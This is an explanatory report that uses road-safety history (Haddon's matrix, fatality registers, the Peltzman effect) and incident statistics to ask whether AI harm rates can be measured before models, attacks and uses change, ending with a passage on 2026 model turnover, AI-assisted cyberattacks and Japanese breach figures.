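# Learning from AI incidents when the technology changes faster than the data

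## How did road safety learn from crashes?

An AI incident is an event in which harm occurred and an AI system played a part: a driverless car hits a cyclist, a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, or a criminal clones a voice to empty a bank account. Several organisations now collect reports of these events in the hope of preventing more. Their hope rests mostly on the precedent of road safety. Over about sixty years, the United States cut road deaths per mile driven by four fifths, partly by recording crashes, working out how often they happened and why, and changing cars, roads and rules accordingly. It is much less clear whether this method would work for AI, because developers may replace a model before enough incidents have accumulated to draw conclusions about it.

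### From bad drivers to epidemiology

In the first half of the twentieth century, most people who thought about crashes focused on drivers. William Haddon, a physician who had run the first federal road safety agency, wrote in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that earlier researchers had looked almost exclusively for the failings of the people who set an accident in motion. If a crash is a personal failing, the remedies are lectures and fines, and there is little to learn from the wreck. This view suited carmakers. Haddon was not a neutral observer of them, since by 1980 he headed a research institute funded by insurers and was in the middle of a long fight over crash protection, but his description of the older research is hard to dispute.

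Hugh De Haven, a former engineering student, was the only survivor of a mid-air collision between two training aircraft in 1917, and he spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other airmen. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, relates that he came to believe that with enough crash data, engineers could have removed many causes of death. The common view was that survivors had been lucky. In the 1930s De Haven dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, then gathered newspaper reports of people who had lived through long falls. He calculated the forces on the body in eight of these falls and compared them with the injuries. His 1942 paper, on falls of 50 to 150 feet, led to the conclusion that people can survive enormous impacts if whatever they hit gives way and spreads the load.

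The field's founding result came from mechanics and eight well-described cases, a very small sample. Statistics soon followed. At Cornell University's medical college, De Haven set up a standard form for crash reports so that researchers could code injuries from many crashes and analyse them together. The coded reports showed that researchers could generalise from one person's injuries to another's. New York's chief medical examiner had objected that this was impossible because no two humans are alike.

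In 1949, John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that injuries cluster by season, place and income, as diseases do. *From monocausality to systems thinking* recounts his comparison of a nightclub fire with a typhoid outbreak among circus performers, which both had the same sharp early peak of cases. Gordon also sorted the causes of injury under three headings from epidemiology: the host (the person), the agent (in an infection, the germ) and the environment. Haddon thought Gordon had misidentified the agent. Gordon had named objects such as a loose board or a glass door, but people get hurt without either, and Haddon instead defined the agent as the energy that reaches the body.

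### The Haddon matrix

Haddon's best-known tool is a grid of nine cells that crosses those three headings (person, vehicle and environment) with three phases of a crash. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (1970), he divided a crash into the period leading up to it, the collision itself, which lasts a fraction of a second, and the aftermath, when the injured survive or die.

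In an invented but ordinary crash from the mid-1960s, a man driving home from a bar on a wet night slides off a bend and hits a utility pole. He dies in the ambulance an hour later, and his passenger survives. Each cell below gives one factor that contributed to his death and one countermeasure, a change that might have prevented or reduced the harm.

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
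| Pre-crash | The driver is drunk and going too fast. Police could enforce a drink-driving law. | Worn tyres lose their grip. A yearly inspection could catch them. | The bend has no lights or warning sign. The state could add both. |
| Crash | He is not wearing a belt. A law could require him to. | The rigid steering column hits his chest. A column that collapses would absorb the blow. | The pole stands firm at the roadside. A breakaway pole would snap. |
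| Post-crash | The passenger does not know how to slow the bleeding. First-aid training would help. | Fuel leaks, and rescuers hold back for fear of fire. A stronger tank would not leak. | The ambulance is slow and its crew untrained. The town could set standards for both. |

A police officer at the scene would probably write "drunk, speeding" and close the file. That is correct, but it fills only one of the nine cells. Haddon complained that routine accident investigations rarely examined the vehicle and so rarely found fault with it. His evidence that vehicles mattered came instead from death rates, which fell where inspection programmes began, most of all among poorer people, who drove worse cars. This is only a correlation, and places that introduce inspections may be improving in other ways too. Haddon also had evidence for the bottom right cell. He cited a survey of 133 cities and towns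 in which 38% had no agency controlling who could set up an ambulance service.

Haddon often split "environment" into physical and sociocultural parts. A later paper, *A life course approach to injury prevention*, places speed limits and staged licensing for new drivers in the pre-crash environment cell.

It is useful to fill in all nine cells of Haddon's matrix because the earliest cause may not be the easiest to remove. Haddon used polio as a comparison. Closing swimming pools keeps children away from the virus, but vaccination, which acts later in the chain, works better and does not depend on children changing their behavior every summer. Similarly, a collapsible steering column protects drunk drivers even when campaigns against drinking have not changed their behavior.

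The matrix sorts causes and options but does not measure them. The tyres and the pole sit in neighbouring boxes, but a transport department cannot use the table to work out which of them killed more people last year or how many lives a breakaway pole would save for its price. Haddon offered the matrix as an aid to thinking and said it was not a formula for action. He drew an extra row at the bottom for results, but someone has to collect the data to fill it.

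### The learning cycle

The numbers come from a cycle of five steps: recording crashes, dividing their number by exposure, looking for causes, choosing a countermeasure, and checking whether it worked. Gordon outlined most of this cycle in 1949.

The second step is the easiest to overlook. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, and on the roads the usual measure is miles driven. Dividing harmful events by exposure gives a harm rate:

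deaths per 100 million miles = deaths ÷ miles driven × 100,000,000

The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 39,254 deaths and about 3.294 trillion miles driven for 2024, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Death counts alone can mislead because they don't account for how much people drive. Between 1966 and 1972, annual deaths rose by 9%, from 50,894 to 55,600, but miles driven rose by 36%, so the death rate fell by a fifth. In 2020, the count understated the increase in risk. Deaths rose by 7% even though Americans drove 11% less than the year before, and the rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34.

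The choice of denominator also matters. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that between 1975 and 2024 deaths fell by 64% per mile but by only 44% per person, because people now drive more. In the 1960s, Haddon persuaded designers to plan for crashes, which some people considered too rare to plan around, largely by counting injuries over a car's lifetime instead of per mile. Crashes were rare per mile, but he estimated that at least one car in five would injure someone inside it before it was scrapped, and one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian.

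Once researchers have rates, they can compare groups, such as belted and unbelted occupants, roads with and without guard rails, or drunk and sober drivers. The differences suggest causes, and the matrix helps to list possible countermeasures. After a countermeasure is introduced, researchers can use the same records to check whether the rate changed. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did this for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (NHTSA, 2017) gives estimates of 896 lives saved in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015.

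### The 1966 laws and the register of deaths

Before 1966, learning from crashes depended on scattered enthusiasts. On 9 September 1966, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that he told the guests that traffic had killed nearly three times as many Americans that century as all the country's wars. The first law led to federal standards for new vehicles, and the second led to standards for state safety programmes.

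Haddon, by then in charge of carrying this out, described standards for every phase of his scheme. They covered brakes and driver licensing before the crash; belts, windshields and steering columns during it; and fuel tanks and ambulance crews after it. Another standard covered record systems, and its purpose, in his words, was the "quantitative rather than speculative identification of problems".

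A full national register took another nine years. Since 1975 NHTSA has run what is now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of every crash in which a motor vehicle was travelling on a public road and somebody died within 30 days. For each crash, the register records the place, time and circumstances, the people involved, the type of vehicle and how it was moving, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Because the definition is fixed, deaths in 1980 can be compared with deaths in 2020. Organisations that count differently get different rates for the same year. For 2023, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, using deaths from the National Center for Health Statistics, while FHWA gives 1.26.

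The register is also fairly quick. NHTSA publishes estimates within months and corrects them as police reports come in. The later corrections are small. For 2023, FHWA's table has 40,901 deaths, and the final FARS count is 41,025 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate*, 2026).

### How much safer the roads became, and why

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
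|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1975 | 45,500 | 1,328 | 3.43 |
| 1985 | 43,825 | 1,775 | 2.47 |
| 1995 | 41,817 | 2,423 | 1.73 |
| 2005 | 43,510 | 2,989 | 1.46 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

The figures up to 2024 come from FHWA and the last row from NHTSA. In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), NHTSA estimated a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. At the 1966 rate, the miles Americans drove in 2025 would have resulted in about 183,000 deaths.

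The 1966 laws and the science behind them probably don't explain the whole difference, because the fatality rate was falling long before then. FHWA's rate fell from 21.02 in 1923 to 4.92 in 1961, a drop of more than three quarters with no federal vehicle standards. It then rose for several years, which is part of why Congress acted. On average, the rate fell by nearly 4% a year from 1923 to 1961 and by less than 3% a year from 1966 to 2025. Better roads, older and more experienced drivers and faster medical care may all have contributed in both periods, and their effects cannot be separated using the fatality rate alone.

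Measuring the effect of the countermeasures requires an estimate of how many people would have died without them. Suppose a device cuts the risk of death in a crash by 40%, and 600 people with the device die in a given year. Without it, 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 would have died, so the device saved 400. In 2015, Charles Kahane of NHTSA used this kind of calculation for nearly every safety technology in cars and light trucks, and estimated that they saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of those, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

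The total covers vehicle technology whether or not a law required it, including devices that carmakers fitted before a standard applied and improvements that no standard ever called for. Later accounts often omit this. For example, a history of injury prevention by the CDC, the US public health agency, attributes an earlier version of the estimate (328,551 lives up to 2002) to the federal standards, which overstates their effect. The estimates for the years before 1975 are also less certain than the rest, because FARS did not yet exist and Kahane had to extend the model backwards.

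### Do drivers take the gains back?

For belts and steering columns, this arithmetic has a deeper problem because it starts from the crashes that happened. If a belt makes a driver feel safe enough to go faster, some of those crashes result from the belt, and the calculation cannot separate them from the rest.

The economist Sam Peltzman raised this objection in 1975. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the first wave of federal requirements and compared it with the actual rate. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists those requirements as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit at all. Peltzman's explanation was that drivers take more risks when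 they are better protected, which shifts harm from the people inside the car to pedestrians and others outside. The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975) contains a more cautious claim, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Other researchers re-examined Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, compared it with studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found that the rules had saved lives, with little or no sign of an offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did respond to the rules, but that the engineering gains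 were much larger than the effect of that response.

A full offset therefore seems wrong, while a partial one is plausible, though nobody has established its size. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) pointed out that most tests find some offsetting, but most also rely on aggregate data, such as national totals, which cannot show how a particular driver behaves before and after changing cars. Even with some fifty thousand deaths a year to study and a decent estimate of miles driven, economists still disagreed about whether a set of major safety rules had saved anyone.

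### What the method needed

Roads suited this way of learning because crashes are numerous and similar. The United States still has about a hundred road deaths a day, and a chest hits a steering column in much the same way in Ohio as in Texas, so researchers can record both crashes on a standard form and count them together.

Cars also change slowly. New models appear every year, but old ones stay in use for a decade or more, and the human chest does not change at all. The yearly benefit from stability control rose as equipped cars gradually replaced older ones. Slow replacement delays the spread of safety features, but it makes crash statistics more useful, because a rate measured over the past three years still describes most of the cars on the road today.

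Road safety also relied on mileage data, which comes from public traffic estimates, separate from the crash reports, and which no carmaker has to agree to release. Without it, the country could have counted deaths but not known whether they rose because driving had become more dangerous or because people were driving more.

Finally, hardly anyone on the road is trying to crash. Peltzman's drivers respond to a safer car, perhaps by speeding up, but when a highway department puts a guard rail in front of a pole, they do not look for a way around it.

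## How many incidents does a harm rate need, and when does it go out of date?

The United States has about a hundred road deaths a day, enough to show within a few months whether driving has become more dangerous. An AI harm that comes to light once a month is much harder to measure, especially if the developer replaces the system in the meantime. An estimated harm rate needs many incidents to be precise, and it becomes less accurate as the true rate changes from what it was when those incidents happened. But collecting more incidents takes time, and the older ones become less relevant while the analyst waits.

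### How much of a count is chance

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice at a perfectly steady rate and somebody catches every case. The monthly count will still vary. If the incidents are independent of each other, a count that averages n typically strays from its average by about √n, so its relative error is

√n ÷ n = 1 ÷ √n

A rate estimated from four incidents has a standard error of about 50%. With 25 incidents the standard error is 20%, and with 100 it is 10%, so halving it takes four times as many incidents. The true rate differs from the estimate by more than one standard error about one time in three, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

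A complete register does not remove this error. The CDC's standards for death rates treat the number of deaths that occurred as one of many that the same circumstances could have produced. This variation matters most when there are few deaths, perhaps fewer than 100.

Checking whether a countermeasure worked takes more incidents than measuring a single rate, because the counts before and after are both uncertain. Suppose a developer records 100 incidents before a fix and 80 after it, a 20% fall, with the same amount of use. Even if the fix did nothing, the two counts would typically differ by about √(100 + 80) ≈ 13, and they would differ by 20 or more about one time in seven. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 20% fall at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer would need about 350 incidents before the fix and 280 after.

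All of this assumes that incidents are independent, which AI incidents often aren't. If 100 fraud reports come from ten campaigns with ten victims each, they carry about as much information as ten independent events, so the error in the estimated rate is over 30%.

### What a clean record can show

If a system has caused no known harm over N units of exposure, 1 ÷ √n is useless, but the clean record still limits how high the true rate can be. At a true rate r, the expected number of incidents is rN and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time comes from

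e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3 ÷ N

When no harm has yet occurred, doctors use the rule of three to estimate how high the risk could still be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%.

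Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The result is an upper limit, so it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A chatbot company that learns of harm only through complaints could have no recorded harm in a billion conversations and still know very little about how often harm occurs.

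### Where the 275 million miles come from

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns driverless cars. Developers had been presenting their test mileage to Congress, and Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. Their benchmark was the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. For a car with exactly that rate, the probability of completing one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the probability of completing n such miles is R multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than the benchmark, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

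Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. That distance has barely changed, since NHTSA puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles.

The most favourable case is one in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a self-driving fleet's death rate to within 20% would take (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing it. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion.

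Measuring the rate of more common harms takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to demonstrate that it matches the human rate. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had passed 20 million by 2020, and robotaxi fleets have driven far more since.

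The figure of 275 million miles also leaves out what an assessor already knows about the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, started from a partial belief about the car's safety and assumed the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with it. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

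A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a constant rate, although no developer would leave its software unchanged for twelve years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) listed this first among the calculation's limits. He wrote that every software update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience before it, as does every change in the surroundings. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal crash may also force a redesign that makes the fatality data obsolete.

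### The best window when the rate is moving

This report uses "turnover" to mean the replacement of the models, attack methods or uses that a body of harm data describes. Turnover produces stale statistics, which are harm rates that were correct for the period measured but no longer describe the present. An analyst can reduce staleness by counting only recent incidents, but the smaller count increases random error. The best compromise between the two can be found with simple algebra.

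Suppose incidents arrive at λ a month, use is steady, and the true rate changes each month by a fraction g of its present level. The analyst averages over the last W months. A typical incident in that window is W/2 months old, so drift throws the estimate off by about gW/2. The window holds λW incidents, so the relative variance from chance is 1/(λW). Adding the square of the drift error to the variance gives

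total squared error = (gW/2)² + 1/(λW)

A longer window increases the drift term and shrinks the chance term. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when g²W/2 = 1/(λW²), or

W = (2/(λg²))^(1/3)

For a rate that changes by 10% a month (g = 0.1), the formulas give these approximate errors:

| Incidents a month | Window | Incidents in window | Error from chance | Error from drift | Combined error |
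|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 10 | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.7 months (best) | 27 | 19% | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 6 months | 60 | 13% | 30% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.8 months (best) | 6 | 41% | 29% | 51% |

If the harm rate were constant, collecting incidents for longer would make any of these estimates as precise as needed. When the rate drifts, the error is at least about 1.09 × (g/λ)^(1/3) even with the best window, where g is the speed of drift and λ is the number of incidents a month. Waiting longer doesn't reduce this minimum. Halving it takes eight times as many incidents a month or one eighth of the drift. Reaching 10% at this speed of change would take about 130 incidents a month.

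For comparison, NHTSA's estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply about 3,050 road deaths a month and a rate that fell by roughly 0.66% a month. The best window for estimating the current rate is therefore about two and a half months, with an error of about 1.4%. An analyst would want a full year of data to even out seasonal variation, and the error from drift would still be only about 4%.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same trade-off for machine learning on data that change over time. Earlier researchers had shown that the cube root is the best guarantee available in general there too, but they had to know the speed of the drift in advance, which nobody knows for AI harm. The paper's method doesn't require it. The analyst starts with a very short window, compares its estimate with that from a window twice as long,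 and keeps doubling until the two differ by more than chance would explain. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible, though the constant is large. With half a dozen incidents, chance could explain the difference between almost any two windows, so the method is of little help for rare harms.

### Do enough incidents happen before the system is replaced?

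The number of incidents a system will produce during its life is easy to estimate:

expected incidents = uses per day × harms per use × days in service

Suppose a chatbot is used ten million times a day and stays in service for 180 days. The 180 days is an assumption, because how quickly chatbots are replaced is a separate question.

| How often the harm occurs | Time to reach 100 incidents | Expected incidents in 180 days | What the count can support |
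|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million uses | 10 days | 1,800 | A rate with an error of about 2% |
| Once in 100 million uses | 2.7 years | 18 | A rate with an error of about 24% |
| Once in 10 billion uses | 274 years | 0.18 | Usually only an upper limit |
| Once a decade | 1,000 years | 0.05 | Usually only an upper limit |

Whether AI changes too fast for statistics depends on how often the harm occurs. For a harm that occurs in one use in a million, the developer could measure the rate, introduce a fix and measure again within a couple of months. But if a disaster happens once a decade, the system will almost certainly be out of use before the first case. By the rule of three, a year without a disaster rules out only rates above three a year. Showing that the disaster happens no more than once a decade would take thirty years without one, with the system unchanged.

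### What old incidents are worth

How many incidents can go into a harm rate depends largely on whether those from earlier versions still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a claim about a car's reliability only if it used the same version of the software, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues that assessors tend to reuse old evidence in full or discard it altogether, and that neither is satisfactory.

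Medical statisticians have a middle way, which they developed to let an old clinical trial inform a new one. They call it the power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. For incident counts with no other prior information, this amounts to treating each old incident, and each old unit of exposure, as a fraction a of a new one:

rate = (a × old incidents + new incidents) ÷ (a × old exposure + new exposure)

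*From priors to performance* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that setting *a*, the weight on the old data, to 0 ignores that data, while setting it to 1 pools everything. Suppose an old chatbot caused 400 incidents in 100 million conversations, or 4 per million, and its replacement has caused 6 in its first 2 million, or 3 per million. The new figure alone has an error of about 40%. Full pooling gives 3.98 per million, which is almost the same as the old rate.

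*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) derives the best value of a. Applied to incident counts, its formula implies that if the true rates of the two versions differ by a fraction r, the old data are worth at most about 1/r² incidents, however many there are. The cap is 25 incidents for a 20% difference and four for a 50% difference. A count of 25 has a sampling error of 20%, so beyond that point a 20% difference between the versions matters more than the precision of the old rate. In the example, where r is 20%, the 400 old incidents are worth about 23.5, which makes a about 0.06 and the estimated rate 3.7 per million.

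The analyst does not need to know r precisely, because doubling a from its best value reduces accuracy only slightly. But Reznik shows that pooling a large, incompatible set of old data at full weight is much worse than using no old data.

Records without failures lose value in a similar way. In a worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 old driving scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 new ones, and the benefit of adding more old scenarios levelled off. The car was the same, and only the season had changed, from winter to summer. Extending the method to software updates is still future work.

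Zhao and colleagues consider an update in the 2020 paper. Version A of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for their optimistic assessor to accept that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty B needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than A needed from scratch. B needs more because the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in A before it drove a mile, but is only 80% sure that the update did no harm, a doubt that more driving by A cannot resolve.

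### Testing whether versions resemble each other

These methods all rest on a guess about how similar successive versions are, which an analyst can test on earlier releases. If two versions have 100 incidents each and equal exposure, their measured harm rates will typically differ by about 14% through chance alone. If past pairs of that size have typically differed by 25%, the real change per release is about √(0.25² − 0.14²), or 21%. The previous version's data then provide about as much information about the new version's harm rate as two dozen incidents from the new version would.

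This works only for harms that are already common enough to measure version by version. With few incidents, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The new chatbot above had 6 incidents where the old rate would predict 8, which is consistent with no change. But if its true rate were half the old one, it would still produce 6 or more incidents about one time in five. It is also unsafe to let an algorithm choose the discount. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that when the usual method estimates the discounting parameter *a* from the data, *a* tends to zero as the datasets grow if there is any discrepancy between old and new, and does not settle at 1 even when they agree perfectly. Reznik considers the first result correct behaviour, because a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset can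 still be worth 25 incidents, but considers the second a real loss of information.

Past resemblance is also weak evidence about a release that differs in kind, such as a chatbot that can now send emails and spend money. For such a release, it may be better to discount the old data selectively. *From priors to performance* covers one method, LEAP, which treats the old data as a mixture and borrows mainly from the cases that look like the new ones. Data on bad medical advice might still apply to the new chatbot, but the old data contain nothing about unauthorised payments.

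These tests require an incident record that names the version and describes the failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. Its log might show four failures but not whether each was needless braking or a missed danger. They found that assessors who try to allow for the missing detail by being cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

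Aviation needs less data at the outset because it builds confidence in an aircraft type in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that test flights before certification, perhaps a thousand of them, could never show that a type will be safe over its whole life, which may run to a hundred million flights or more. They can support confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide the evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group first, so that an early mistake affects fewer people than it would if the model reached millions on its first day. Each stage could then provide evidence for widening access, provided that the developer does not change the model much between stages.

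## How fast do AI models, attacks and uses change?

The calculations above used two invented figures, a chatbot that stays in service for 180 days and a harm rate that changes by 10% a month. Release records and security data from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough check on both, and show that models, attack methods and uses change at different speeds.

### Models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes retirement dates for the versions that other companies build into their software. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, where a model's name usually includes a date that roughly marks the start of service. The retirement date for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 comes from *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a customer notice from the automation company Make. The dates for Claude 1.0 come from endoflife.date, a community tracker.

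| Model | Start of service | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.0 | March 2023 | November 2024 | 20 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |

These models lasted at least twice as long as the assumed 180 days, but new versions came out much faster than old ones were retired. Going by the dates in the model names, Sonnet 4 came 84 days after Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 came 138 days after Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.1 came 83 days after Opus 4. Sonnet 4 remained available until June 2026, more than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

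How much this affects an estimated harm rate depends on how quickly users move to the newer model. The chatbot in the earlier example has ten million uses a day and a harm that occurs once in 100 million uses. If everybody stays with one version for 12 months, about 36 incidents accumulate, and the estimated rate has an error of about 17%. If everybody switches after 84 days, only about eight incidents accumulate, and the error is about 35%.

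Several versions of a model are in use at once. In early 2026 Anthropic listed at least six active models and another awaiting retirement, so an incident report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated filters that developers run on a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can tighten or loosen these filters without changing the model's name, so even the full name doesn't show how they were set, and a change in them may change the harm rate.

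When a developer retires a model, it stops working for all of the developer's customers at once, whereas old cars leave the road gradually. Make, for example, warned that any request to Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after 15 June 2026 would return an error. Many customers carry on with the same tasks on a new model, so comparing incidents before and after the switch is cleaner than comparing the owners of old and new cars, who differ in other ways. Developers cannot withdraw copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so somebody could misuse one years after its successors appeared.

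### Attack methods

Attackers' tools tend to change faster than the weaknesses they exploit. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had combined cheap open models with AI-driven software originally meant for authorised security testing. This software works faster than a person, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. The agency named several such tools but attached little importance to the names, since "different tools come and go". None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

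Records of software flaws also suggest that known weaknesses stay useful to attackers for a long time. Reported security flaws normally receive a number in a public catalogue, and the security firm VulnCheck tracks which of these attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 had been public for a median of 80 days when that evidence appeared.

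Google's security researchers likewise attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to the rapid use of dangerous known flaws, and much less to large numbers of previously unknown ones. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) describes one flaw that a group of attackers was using within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups had joined in within a week. Attackers do not need new methods as long as many organisations are slow to install fixes.

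There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the NCSC's judgement of "not novel". First, the agency can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. It found current tools noisy and easy to detect, but warned that this could change if later tools were designed for stealth, so its account may omit quieter or more original attacks. Second, a record of past attacks gives little warning of a jump in capability. A week after its November message, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two messages are compatible, because the November one concerned weaknesses that attackers had already used and the December one concerned what AI can now do.

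### Uses

The largest recent change in use is the spread of AI agents, which take actions such as browsing the web or operating a computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained settings, and many were for finance and business operations. In September, Meta released an agent system called Muse, which soon had more than four million users.

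Agents make it harder to choose a measure of exposure. A mile was the same distance in 1966 and 2024, but a conversation with a chatbot and a session with an agent have little in common. Suppose a chatbot gives five answers in a conversation, an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and each answer or action is equally likely to cause harm. Harm per session would then be 20 times higher for the agent, while harm per answer or action would be the same for both. Both measures are valid, but a historical series that switches from chatbots to agents is useless for tracking risk if the switch isn't disclosed.

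A model's harm rate can also change when people use the same model for different things. Matias and Zhang mention the growing use of AI in healthcare and online child safety. The same rate of mistakes does more damage there than in drafting emails, so a harm rate based on last year's mix of uses may be too low for this year's.

### The Japanese figures for October 2026

In Japan, a baseline for data breaches failed within about two weeks. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, reports of all kinds fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. But between April and June there were 6,101 reports, about a quarter more than the average of the previous four quarters,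 according to MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026).

Reports of unauthorised access, mostly hacking, are a small part of this total. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, gives 1,256 for fiscal 2025 and fewer than 200 a month from April to June 2026. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The regulator received 830 in the first 16 days of October.

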